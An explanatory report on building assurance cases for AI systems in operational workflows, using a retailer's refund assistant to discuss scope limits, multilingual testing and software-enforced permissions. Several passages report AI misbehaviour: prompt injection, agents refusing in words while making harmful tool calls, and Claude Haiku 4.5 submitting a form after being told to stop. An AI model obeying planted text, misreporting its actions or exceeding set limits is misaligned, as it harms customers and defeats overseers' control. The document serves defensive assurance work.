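# Assurance cases for AI systems in operational workflows: linking proportionate evidence to each deployment decision

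## What an assurance case is and which decision it supports

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have written such cases for decades for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment. They mostly call them "safety cases", meaning assurance cases whose main claim is about safety. Researchers and some regulators now recommend assurance cases for AI systems that do everyday work in organisations, such as answering customers or assessing tenders.

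An assurance case is meant to support a specific decision. For example, a retailer has a support assistant that runs on an outside vendor's language model. The retailer must decide whether to let the assistant, in its current configuration, issue refunds of up to $50 to English-speaking customers for the next 90 days. Changing the configuration, amount, language or period would make this a different decision, which may need different evidence.

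A benchmark score cannot settle the deployment decision. Suppose the model gets 95% on a public test of customer-service tasks, and the retailer expects 4,000 refund requests in the period (all figures in this example are invented). If the score carried over exactly, the assistant would mishandle 200 requests, but the retailer couldn't tell from the score what kind of errors they would be. It might well accept 200 wrong payments, which would lose it at most $10,000, but might not accept 200 refusals to customers who were owed money at all if most of those customers wrote in halting English. The retailer also has little reason to expect the score to carry over, because the benchmark used different prompts, different tools and a different refund policy.

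Tests by a model's own developer can miss failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. That model worked on long, open-ended problems, so the gap between testing and use is probably smaller for a task like issuing a $50 refund, but someone still has to argue how far the test results apply to actual use.

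### The configured system

The retailer has to judge the configured system, which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and place in the workflow. Here the system includes the order database, the written refund policy, the payment service with its $50 cap and the staff who handle complaints. If the retailer gives the assistant one more tool, it has a new configured system, even though the model is the same.

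The boundary is this wide because prompts, retrieved documents, tool interfaces and user workflows shape a model's behaviour so strongly that nobody can assess its safety apart from them, according to a review of 112 studies, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by safety engineers at the University of York, starts from much the same position. It proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that takes a whole-system approach to assuring AI.

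### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the configured system that is either true or false, such as "The assistant pays a refund against policy on fewer than 1 in 100 requests." "The assistant is trustworthy" is too vague to be a claim. Evidence is material that other people can inspect, such as a test log or the settings of a payment service. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim.

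The argument is the easiest part of an assurance case to leave out. A log of 1,000 past requests shows only how the assistant handled those requests. To apply that result to the next 90 days, someone has to argue that new requests will resemble the old ones, that the graders understood the refund policy, and that the tested configuration is the one going live. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this step missing in a published template for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), which goes directly from evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them.

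Two notations are in common use. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, or CAE, has the three elements of its name; Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, describe the approach as practised at the British consultancy Adelard. A small CAE tree for the refund decision might read like this:

- Claim: the assistant, in its present configuration, is acceptable for issuing refunds of up to $50 to English-speaking customers for the next 90 days.
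  - Argument: a refund does harm if the policy forbids it, if it exceeds the limit, or if nobody notices the mistake, and the three claims below deal with these cases.
    - Claim: the assistant pays a refund that the policy forbids on fewer than 1 in 100 requests. Evidence: the graded log of past requests.
    - Claim: the payment service lets no refund above $50 through. Evidence: its settings, and a record of staff attempts to get past them.
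    - Claim: staff find and reverse a wrong refund within two working days. Evidence: the results of a drill in which a colleague planted errors.

This tree contains no claim about customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses, because the argument covers only refunds that are issued. A careful reader will soon notice the gap. A fifty-page test report could have the same gap, and it would be much harder to find there. This is a large part of why it helps to write the reasoning down.

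The other notation is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which began at York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is its current definition. A GSN diagram shows each claim as a "goal" in a rectangle, the reasoning that links goals as a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence as a "solution" in a circle. GSN also has symbols for context (such as "English-speaking customers"), assumptions and justifications. An assumption is a statement that the writer has deliberately left without support, such as "Requests over the next 90 days will resemble those in the log." An assumption attached to a strategy applies to the whole branch beneath it, so if a holiday season brings many unfamiliar requests, the reader can trace which claims are in doubt. GSN also forbids loops, so that no claim can support itself.

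The choice of notation hardly matters for a case this small, and indented text is enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats plain claim trees as a simplified form of GSN. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that a tidy diagram does not make an argument true.

### The standard definition and the history behind it

The current edition of the international standard for assurance cases, 15026-2, is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). It defines an assurance case as an auditable record containing a convincing and sound argument, based on tangible evidence, for a claim in a given context. Its predecessor, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), already listed a top-level claim, systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions as the parts of a case. Under the 2022 edition, each item of evidence also has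 its own scope, uncertainty and assumptions. For the refund log, the scope would be English requests of up to $50 in the tested configuration, and the uncertainty would include how often the graders disagreed.

A note to the definition uses "sound" in the logician's sense, meaning that the premises are true and the conclusion necessarily follows from them. This is awkward because no set of test results can establish future behaviour in that sense. The standard's examples suggest writing the limits into the claim, for example, that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of service. The case then has to establish the claim only to a specified level of confidence, which, under the standard, should be proportionate to the risk reduction the system needs. The standard prescribes no notation and sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so a badly reasoned case can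 conform to it.

The practice is much older than the standard. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s and places its conceptual basis in the 1990s. Feakins and colleagues date its first formal introduction in Britain to 1965, also for nuclear power. By the late 1990s, *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield) listed military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that explicitly required a safety case. British aviation authorities issued guidance on safety cases for aerodromes and air traffic services in 2006, and healthcare and high-rise buildings came later.

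Much of this history belongs to a style of regulation in which the authority sets a goal and the operator has to show how it meets it. This style suits AI because detailed rules for something like a refund assistant barely exist. In *Annexe 5*, which is under review after a change in the law, Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO) recommends the method for AI and extends it beyond safety to goals such as fairness. "Assurance case" is therefore the better name for the retailer's document, whose main claim concerns money and fair treatment more than physical harm. The method's long record shows that engineers and regulators found it workable, but is weaker evidence that it prevents accidents.

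### How it differs from cards, registers and certificates

Organisations often hold model cards and system cards, which may seem to serve the same purpose as an assurance case but describe the product before the retailer has connected it to anything. A model card is a developer's short description of a model, with its intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is a longer report that an AI company publishes with a release, usually covering the safeguards as well as the model.

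A risk register comes closer, because it concerns the retailer's own operation. It lists what could go wrong, how likely and serious each risk is, and who is responsible for it. But an entry such as "wrong refunds: medium, cap in place" can stand for years without anyone showing that the cap works. A certificate records that an assessor found that a product, or an organisation's management practices, met a standard on a certain date. A vendor can hold a certificate for how it manages AI and still sell an assistant that misreads the refund policy. All of these documents can go into the case as evidence, provided that someone argues how they are relevant to this deployment.

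### Which classical premises AI weakens

Traditional safety cases depend on premises that AI disrupts almost entirely, according to Lee and colleagues. These premises are that engineers build a control system to a full specification, that they can identify how it fails through systematic analysis, that the certified configuration stays fixed until the next planned change, and that a test has a right answer.

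None of this holds for a large language model. Its abilities come from training on huge amounts of text, and developers discover afterwards what those abilities are. Some failures appear only under conditions close to real use. In prompt injection, for example, the model follows text in a customer's message as if it were an instruction from the retailer. A vendor may update the model without notice. For many tasks, the only comparison is with human staff or an older system, whose accuracy nobody formally certified.

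How much this matters depends on the task, and "almost entirely" seems too strong for a narrow deployment. The written refund policy settles most requests, so a test of the refund assistant has right answers. Tender assessment, Lee and colleagues' case study, is harder because experienced assessors may disagree, and "no worse than the present panel" may be the strongest claim available. If the vendor sells a fixed version of the model, the retailer can restore most of the frozen configuration by contract, at least until the vendor retires that version. The payment service is ordinary software whose cap can hold regardless of what the model does, so a classical argument works for it. Much of the skill in building a case for an AI system probably lies in making the case rely less on the model and more on parts like this.

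Older safety engineering also dealt with more of these problems than the contrast suggests. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cases already covered probabilistic risk, human operators, organisations as well as machines, partly observable systems, and drift in operation. They see a difference in where and when the uncertainty arises, which is after training, after deployment, and partly outside the owner's control. Updating a case is also an old duty. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect owners to maintain the case as the system, its environment or its use changes, and Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as running from the start of development to decommissioning.

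Generality may be the harder problem, because established methods are used to argue about a system in a particular context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, point out that general-purpose AI can go beyond that context. Stating the use narrowly restores some of it, but it is unclear how well AI-specific methods supply the rest. Lee and colleagues support their templates with their own literature review and one worked example. The example shows that people can apply the templates, but not that the resulting decisions are any better.

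### Who does what

The deployment owner runs the workflow and builds or commissions the case. For the refund assistant, this would be someone like the head of customer support, who knows the refund policy and the customers but cannot see how the vendor trained the model.

The developer or vendor has to supply that part. The ICO envisages vendors offering buyers a portfolio of evidence in advance, which buyers then check against their own needs. AI laboratories now draft their own safety cases, but these support a different decision, whether to continue training a model or to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) contains early guidelines, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) expressly excludes companies that build products on frontier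 models. The retailer can cite a laboratory's case as evidence about the model, but still has to make its own case for the refunds.

An independent reviewer, with no stake in the launch, looks for gaps such as the missing claim about wrongful refusals. A competent colleague from another department may be enough for small refunds, while a government tender system might need an outside auditor. The risk owner, who has the authority to accept the residual risk and sign the authorisation record, then decides. Residual risk is the risk that remains after counting only the safeguards that someone has shown to work. The risk owner should not be the deployment owner, who usually wants the launch to go ahead. In a small firm one person may have to fill both roles, which makes the reviewer's independence even more important.

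## Setting limits on tasks, users and languages

A purpose such as "helps customers" is too vague to test, because almost any conversation fits it. Before the retailer can claim anything about its support assistant, it has to turn the purpose into scope limits, or stated boundaries on use. Two people reading the same conversation should be able to agree on whether it falls inside a limit. They could disagree about which refunds are "simple", so a better limit is "refunds on orders delivered in the last 30 days", which a computer can also check against the order database.

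The retailer's limits might look like this (the details are invented):

| Kind of limit | Inside | Outside | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Order tracking; refunds under the written policy | Warranty claims; disputed card payments | A classifier that sorts requests |
| Users | Customers logged in to their own account | Anyone writing on another person's behalf | The login, in part |
| Channel | Chat on the website | Email, phone, social media | The assistant has no connection to them |
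| Data | Order history, delivery address | Card numbers, health details | Database permissions; a filter on messages |
| Jurisdiction | Orders delivered in the United States | All other orders | The address on the order |
| Language | English | Everything else | A language detector |

Ordinary software can check the channel and the delivery address almost perfectly. Checking the task and language requires interpreting what the customer types, and that interpretation will sometimes be wrong.

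The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy AI agents (systems that take actions through software tools), uses a similar list. It defines an agent's operational context as its workflow, users, systems, data classes and jurisdictions. Its "boundaries" also cover prohibited actions and the events that should bring in a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some users are themselves AI agents, which act for consumers and send a growing share of the requests that reach a company's service desk. It also notes that tight limits make an agent easier to control but much less general.

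### The operational design domain

Engineers of self-driving cars call a set of limits like this an operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as the set of operating conditions for which they designed a driving system. The conditions can include weather, place, time of day and type of road. For example, a car might drive itself only on dry motorways in daylight.

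Besides writing down the domain, Hawkins, in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state or gives control back to the driver. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough, they may have to narrow the conditions further. Hawkins also warns that a condition missing from the description may go unexamined. The retailer could easily leave out jurisdiction. An English-speaking customer in Dublin has a right under EU law to cancel most online orders within 14 days, and a refund policy written for the United States may not mention it.

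Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the ODD from driving to AI in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that nobody can assess its risk until someone states the conditions of use. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, apply the idea to agents in banks. Their version of the domain covers the use case, data, operational scope, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. An agent should halt, refuse or escalate when it receives a request outside its domain. For example, a market-research agent should refuse to deal with margin calls (a broker's demands for more collateral). The claim that an agent stays in its domain is therefore testable, and a single case of the agent proceeding with a request outside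 it would disprove the claim.

Both works are proposals, one a position paper and the other a working draft. The analogy with driving is also loose, because a car can measure rain with a sensor, but there is no comparable instrument for determining whether a customer's message counts as English.

### How performance differs between languages

Agents complete fewer tasks in languages other than English, a fairly consistent result across the newest benchmarks. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 agent tasks, including food delivery and customer service, into 23 languages and ran five leading models on them. They grouped the languages by the resources available for language models. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks in the best-resourced group, which includes English, and 44.8% in the least-resourced group, which includes Khmer and Tamil. Across the five models,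 the drop between these two groups ranged from 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points.

Kuang and colleagues also sorted 1,600 failed runs by cause. Tool-use errors and unproductive loops made up larger shares of the failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. Tool errors matter to the retailer because they can move money. On one set of tasks, runs in the low-resource languages also used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens, the units by which vendors charge.

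Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a larger gap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* tested seven agents on a simulated phone with email, contacts and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. When a task counted as solved if the agent managed it at least once in three attempts, every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points on average. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% in English to 73.6% in the other languages, a gap of 9.1 points. Its gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt, and 17.5 points when it had to succeed all three times. A customer who asks for a refund usually gets one attempt, so the best-of-three score overstates how well the agent would serve them.

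Stronger models released since then may well score higher in every language, but that would not mean the gap has closed. When Caciolai and colleagues compared four sizes of an older Qwen model, the gap grew from about 8 points in the smallest to nearly 13 in the largest, because scores improved faster in English than in the other languages.

The evidence on safe behaviour is much more mixed. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models in 194,400 trials across five languages. The models received harmful workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, and tools that could carry them out. When the prompt told them to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 models acted harmfully more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often, and 12 equally often. Portuguese gave a similar result, but Spanish and Mandarin showed no reliable difference from English.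 In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, acted harmfully on 1% of the English requests and 40% of the Hindi ones. Replacing the ethical prompt with a neutral one raised the rate of harmful actions across all models and languages from 2.8% to 13.6%. For many models, the wording of the retailer's prompt may matter more than the customer's language.

Text-only tests are more encouraging. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and over all four languages tested. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower over the four languages than in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest drop was 0.12. English prompts make up a quarter of the four-language set, so the drop on the non-English prompts alone is about a third larger than these figures, but still small for most models. However, these prompts tested only what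 models wrote, and the retailer also has to consider the assistant's actions.

Government institutes have tested agents directly. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how to evaluate models in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) reports a later exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. Two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each language, and people judged the results. Depending on the language, the larger model passed 33% to 57% of tasks and the smaller one 14% to 35%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the larger model, and the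 institutes found no consistent pattern by language.

A low pass rate does not necessarily mean dangerous behaviour, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or failing to operate a tool. Each rate also comes from a single run of a small set. The exercise is more informative about grading. The institutes had two other models judge the same runs, and these disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A company that uses an automated grader to test cheaply may therefore find it least reliable in the languages where the company most needs help.

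So the retailer has good reason to expect more failed tasks in languages other than English, but little basis for predicting whether its assistant will also be less safe. It can find out only by testing its own configured system in each language it wants to support, with enough conversations per language to reveal the failures it cares about.

### Why a translated test can mislead

A badly translated English test can greatly understate how well an agent performs in another language. In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had bilingual linguists correct 165 research tasks that others had machine-translated into five languages. The same agents scored 10.9 to 32.7 points higher on the corrected tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's score in Hindi rose from 29.7% to 62.4%, compared with 79.4% in English, so errors in the test accounted for about two thirds of the apparent gap.

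Many of the faults were in the answer key. One task asked for a three-letter country code, and the translation turned the correct answer, CUB for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub. Elsewhere the key kept the English notation for a chess move, so a correct German answer counted as wrong. Correcting tasks that linguists had flagged for this kind of mismatch between question and answer changed one model's result, from right to wrong or the reverse, 68% of the time, compared with 41% for tasks flagged for poor fluency.

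Kim and colleagues also found a translation that gave away the answer, which would make an agent look better than it is. Safety tests can likewise make an agent look safer than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) separates real refusals from replies that are harmless only because the model failed at the task. If the retailer's assistant pays no forbidden refunds in Thai, it may be unable to pay any refunds in Thai.

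Better translation would remove only part of the gap. For Claude Opus 4.7, Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the grader. One of their cases shows that this division is hard to apply to real customers. A user with two American contacts asks the agent to "delete my contact from the US". The agent asked which one when the request was in English, but deleted both when it was in Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian. Caciolai and colleagues class this as a translation defect, because the translated sentence no longer made clear that the user meant one contact. But these languages often leave number unmarked, so a native speaker could easily write the same sentence. A customer with two recent orders who asks in Chinese for a refund on "my order" would pose the same problem.

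*WorldBench* (2026) avoids translation by building and checking tasks directly in seven languages and eight cultural settings. The retailer has an even better source in the messages customers have already sent its staff. Compared with these messages, a test translated from English will be too tidy and will contain only the requests that English speakers make.

### What a language label misses

"English" is an imprecise limit. A customer may write "refund chahiye, size galat hai", which is Hindi in Latin letters with two English words. Another may write in English but attach a receipt in Polish. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), which concerns far more serious misuse, lists dialect, transliteration and language mixing among the things that can change a model's behaviour.

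Local terms cause problems even when users write in English. An Australian who asks about a "lay-by" means a purchase paid for in instalments before collection, which Americans call "layaway", and the refund policy may treat it differently. A language detector won't flag the term because it is English. The retailer can address this through the jurisdiction limit, or by collecting such terms from past complaints and testing the system on them.

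The written limit therefore needs more than the name of a language. It could read: "The customer's messages and any attached documents are in English; a message with words from another language is outside the limit unless those words are names of people, places or products." Some cases will still be arguable, but graders can at least apply the rule consistently.

### Enforcing the limit

The language check should be a separate step that runs before a message reaches the assistant. If the assistant did the check itself, the result would depend on the same model whose grasp of the language is in doubt. A written refusal is also not good evidence that the assistant took no action. Bonás and colleagues found that in 8.6% of the cases in which a model made a substantive tool call, it refused or objected in words while making a harmful call. An assistant could likewise write "Sorry, I can only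 help in English" and still issue a refund, so the block has to apply to the payment tool as well as to the conversation.

A workable language detector returns one of three results: supported, unsupported or unsure. It checks every message and attachment, since some customers switch languages partway through a conversation. A message containing only "OK" or an order number has too little text to identify the language, so the system can keep the last confident result. The system sends unsupported conversations, along with everything the customer has written so far, to a person who reads the language or has an interpreter.

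When the detector is unsure, the customer gets a fixed reply in several languages asking them to choose one and telling them when a person will answer. Until they choose, the payment tool stays off and the delay doesn't count against their return deadline. A human translator should write this reply in advance. Kuang and colleagues found text in the wrong language, usually English, in 10% to 18% of runs in low-resource languages. In the institutes' exercise, one model's output on Telugu tasks was in Telugu only about half the time.

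Some conversations will get past the check. Suppose the assistant faces 10,000 conversations and 5% of them, or 500, are in unsupported languages. A detector that misses 2% of those sends 490 to staff and lets 10 through. (If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,500, staff receive 95 English conversations that they did not need to see, which is the cost of making the detector stricter.)

Whether 10 such conversations are acceptable depends on what the assistant may do in them. If it can only look up a delivery date, the likely result is a confused customer. If it can pay one refund of up to $50 per conversation, the retailer could lose at most $500. The assistant could also refuse these 10 customers money they are owed, in a language they may not read, and they might never complain. If it could close accounts, even 10 conversations might be too many. The retailer has no test results for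 these conversations, so it should assume that all of them go wrong and decide whether it could accept that outcome. If it could not, restricting what the assistant can do will probably help more than slightly improving the detector.

The 2% is also an average, and detectors do not miss at random. Suppose 20 of the 500 conversations are in Hindi typed in Latin letters, and the detector misses 8 of those and 2 of the other 480. The overall miss rate is still 2%, but for that group it is 40%. The retailer would see this only if it measured the miss rate for each group separately.

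### Between exclusion and full release

A language limit protects customers from an untested system, but it also denies some of them the service. If English speakers get a refund in a minute and Spanish speakers wait two days for a bilingual colleague, the limit has caused a harm that won't appear in any log of the assistant's errors. Some customers will use machine translation or write in limited English to get the faster service, and the language detector will classify their messages as English. The English test set should therefore include messages like theirs.

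The retailer has options short of full release. It can commit to the same waiting time for the staff queue, if it can pay for the staff. It can let the assistant track orders in Spanish while staff handle refunds, or let it draft refund decisions for a Spanish-speaking employee to approve. These arrangements also produce real conversations, which the retailer will need as evidence if it wants to add the language later.

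A team can also limit a deployment by changing less of the system at once. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. With everything in English, three models completed 62% of tasks on average. They completed 61% when only the conversation was in the other language. When the tool descriptions, policies and database were in that language too, they completed 51%, and only 45% in Thai. In this last condition, the shop was the hardest of the three settings for every model.

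This benchmark used simulated customers, and a 62% success rate in English is too low for a refund service to rely on. Still, the comparison suggests that a retailer that wants to serve Thai speakers should keep its refund policy and tools in English at first, let the assistant converse in Thai, and have a Thai-speaking employee check the refunds.

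## Setting limits on what the system may do

Once a conversation is within the scope limits, the harm it can do depends mainly on which actions the assistant can take. The same is true of a conversation that gets past the language check.

An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, and its autonomy is its freedom to choose among them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates the two because the action-space depends on the agent's tools and its permissions for those tools, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. For example, two refund assistants could both have a payment tool with a $50 limit, but one has to follow a fixed procedure (check the order date, check the policy, pay or refuse), while the other has instructions to resolve the complaint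 by whatever steps seem best. With either assistant, staff might approve every action, only payments, or only payments above some amount, or they might just audit the log afterwards.

IMDA divides its risk factors for agents into those that make a failure worse and those that make one more likely. A failure is worse in a field with little tolerance for error, or if the agent can access sensitive data or external systems, write as well as read, choose from a wide range of actions, or take actions that are hard to reverse. A failure is more likely with more autonomy, a more complex task, exposure to external systems, a third-party agent whose workings the organisation cannot see, or several agents that interact. External access appears in both groups because the agent can send data out and can also take in text that an attacker has planted. IMDA doesn't weight the factors, and it collected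 its advice from agencies and companies, so the list works better as a checklist than as a score.

More detailed instructions should make wrong refunds rarer, but they don't limit the largest possible refund, which depends on the payment tool. A retailer that doesn't yet know how often its assistant will make mistakes should therefore start by restricting the actions it can take.

### Sorting actions by what they change

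Action types group the system's possible actions by what they change and whether anyone can undo the change. The retailer can begin by asking whether an action only reads data or also writes it, whether its effects stay inside the company, and how much money it can move.

Read access and internal writes can carry risks that are easy to miss. An assistant that can read every customer's orders may repeat one customer's details to another, even though reading an order changes nothing. An internal write can also have effects outside the company. If the assistant marks a parcel as "returned" in the warehouse system, and that system automatically refunds returns, the assistant can issue refunds without using the payment tool. IMDA warns that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers an obligation such as a contract or a sale.

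For reversibility, Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes four classes, as part of a method for evaluating deployed AI systems that nobody has yet validated. The retailer's actions might fall into them like this:

- R0, no external effect: the assistant looks up an order or drafts a reply that nobody has sent.
- R1, automatically reversible: it creates a return label, which the shipping system can cancel.
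- R2, reversible only with effort or compensation: it pays a refund that the policy forbids, and staff have to ask the customer for the money back.
- R3, irreversible: it tells one customer where another lives.

The class of an action depends partly on the system around it. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, while Srivastava treats a wrong refund as partially reversible. Either classification could be right, depending on the payment service. If the service holds each refund for two working days before paying it out, staff can cancel a wrong one without losing money, which moves refunds close to R1, but every customer owed a refund waits two working days longer.

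### When a reply is an action

A chatbot with no payment tool can still cost its owner money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduced fare.

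Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

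Business Law Today notes that this was not a court decision. The airline also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared company might do better elsewhere. Even so, the case shows why the retailer should list statements to customers among the assistant's actions. A $50 cap on payments would not have limited the damages here, because the harm came from a statement to a customer. The World Economic Forum likewise treats the authority to make binding commitments as something an organisation must grant explicitly.

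A statement about refund terms probably belongs in class R3. The retailer can send a correction the next day, but by then the customer may have bought something because of the original statement.

### A permission table for the refund workflow

The World Economic Forum recommends marking each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. For consequential actions, it also wants a record of why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and where problems go. A short version for the retailer could look like this (the details are invented):

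| Action | Reversibility | Status | Cap | Approver | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No external effect | Permitted | The logged-in customer's own orders | None | Order database |
| Create a return label | Automatic | Permitted | One per order | None | Shipping system |
| Refund up to $50 | With effort | Permitted | One per order; $2,500 a day in total | None | Payment service |
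| Second refund to the same customer within 30 days | With effort | Conditional | $50; counts towards the daily total | Support supervisor | Payment service |
| State the refund terms | Irreversible | Conditional | Approved wording only | Policy owner, in advance | Reply templates |
| Refund above $50 | With effort | Prohibited | None | None | Payment service |
| Promise an exception to the policy | Irreversible | Prohibited | None | None | A filter on replies, in part |
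| Close an account | Irreversible | Prohibited | None | None | The assistant has no tool for it |

"Prohibited" applies only to the assistant, and staff can still take these actions. Any action missing from the table should also count as prohibited, in line with IMDA's advice to deny new actions by default until someone has set an approval policy for them. If the retailer later wants to widen a permission, it needs new evidence to support the change.

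The approver can sometimes give approval in advance. For example, the policy owner approves the wording of the refund terms once, and the assistant then reuses it. The World Economic Forum accepts software rules as checkpoints where there are too many actions for people to review. Too many conditional rows would be a mistake, because a supervisor who receives 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

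The last column is the most useful for finding weak limits. Under the World Economic Forum's method, the design is incomplete until every limit on the system's authority has a technical enforcement point. The weakest entry is the filter on promises, which can catch "we will refund you in full" but may miss "don't worry, you'll get your money back".

### How one company sorted its IT tickets

IMDA's framework includes a worked example from Dayos, a Singapore company that sells software for automating office work. Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent built on its product. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

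The scores put ticket types into three tiers. The lowest tier, about 60% of tickets, includes password resets, access requests and questions about status. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it or objects, without involving an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these cases every two weeks, using the agent's logged reasoning and confidence score. For another 30% of tickets, such as failed connections between systems and changes to the chart of accounts, the agent reads logs, looks for the cause and proposes a fix, which runs only after an engineer approves it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions and the release of new software into live use.

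Dayos, describing its own product, reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It does not report how often the agent made mistakes, what the audits found, how many proposals the engineers rejected, or how it combined the three scores. The example therefore shows that a company can sort its work this way and operate on that basis, but not that Dayos sorted its work correctly.

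Dayos treats everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, including password resets, which looks doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can lock the impostor out, but they cannot undo the harm if the impostor has already read the victim's email. With an audit every two weeks, the impostor might have most of that time before anyone notices. Reversibility depends on how soon someone finds the error, so the retailer should record that time next to the class.

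It is also unclear how the top tier's limits are enforced. The agent itself judges each ticket's urgency and complexity, so it could mistake a security change for a routine access request. That mistake would matter little if the agent's account lacked permission to make security changes, but it could cause a security incident if the only barrier were an instruction to leave such tickets alone.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in the software

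The retailer could write "never refund more than $50" in the assistant's prompt, and the assistant would usually comply. But the model processes that rule along with the rest of the conversation, including whatever the customer types, and it may misapply the rule or follow a planted instruction instead. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one such failure from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page.

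When the payment server enforces the refund limit instead, the assistant sends it an order number and an amount. The server looks up the order, confirms that it belongs to the logged-in customer, adds up any earlier refunds and compares the total with the limit. If any check fails, the server refuses the refund, however persuasive the conversation was. Srivastava's hypothetical refund agent has such limits per refund and per day.

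Such a check still depends on the model if the model supplies its inputs. For example, if the assistant's request includes a field stating that a supervisor has approved the refund, the assistant can fill in that field wrongly. The approval should come from the supervisor's own login. The retailer should also give the assistant a narrow refund tool rather than a browser logged in to the payment service's website. IMDA notes that an agent with a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them, which would make most rows of the permission table unenforceable.

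Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes a stricter arrangement in another of IMDA's case studies. Its agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so it cannot leak them. This too is a company's own account, and the ceiling would not catch the error if the agent overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount.

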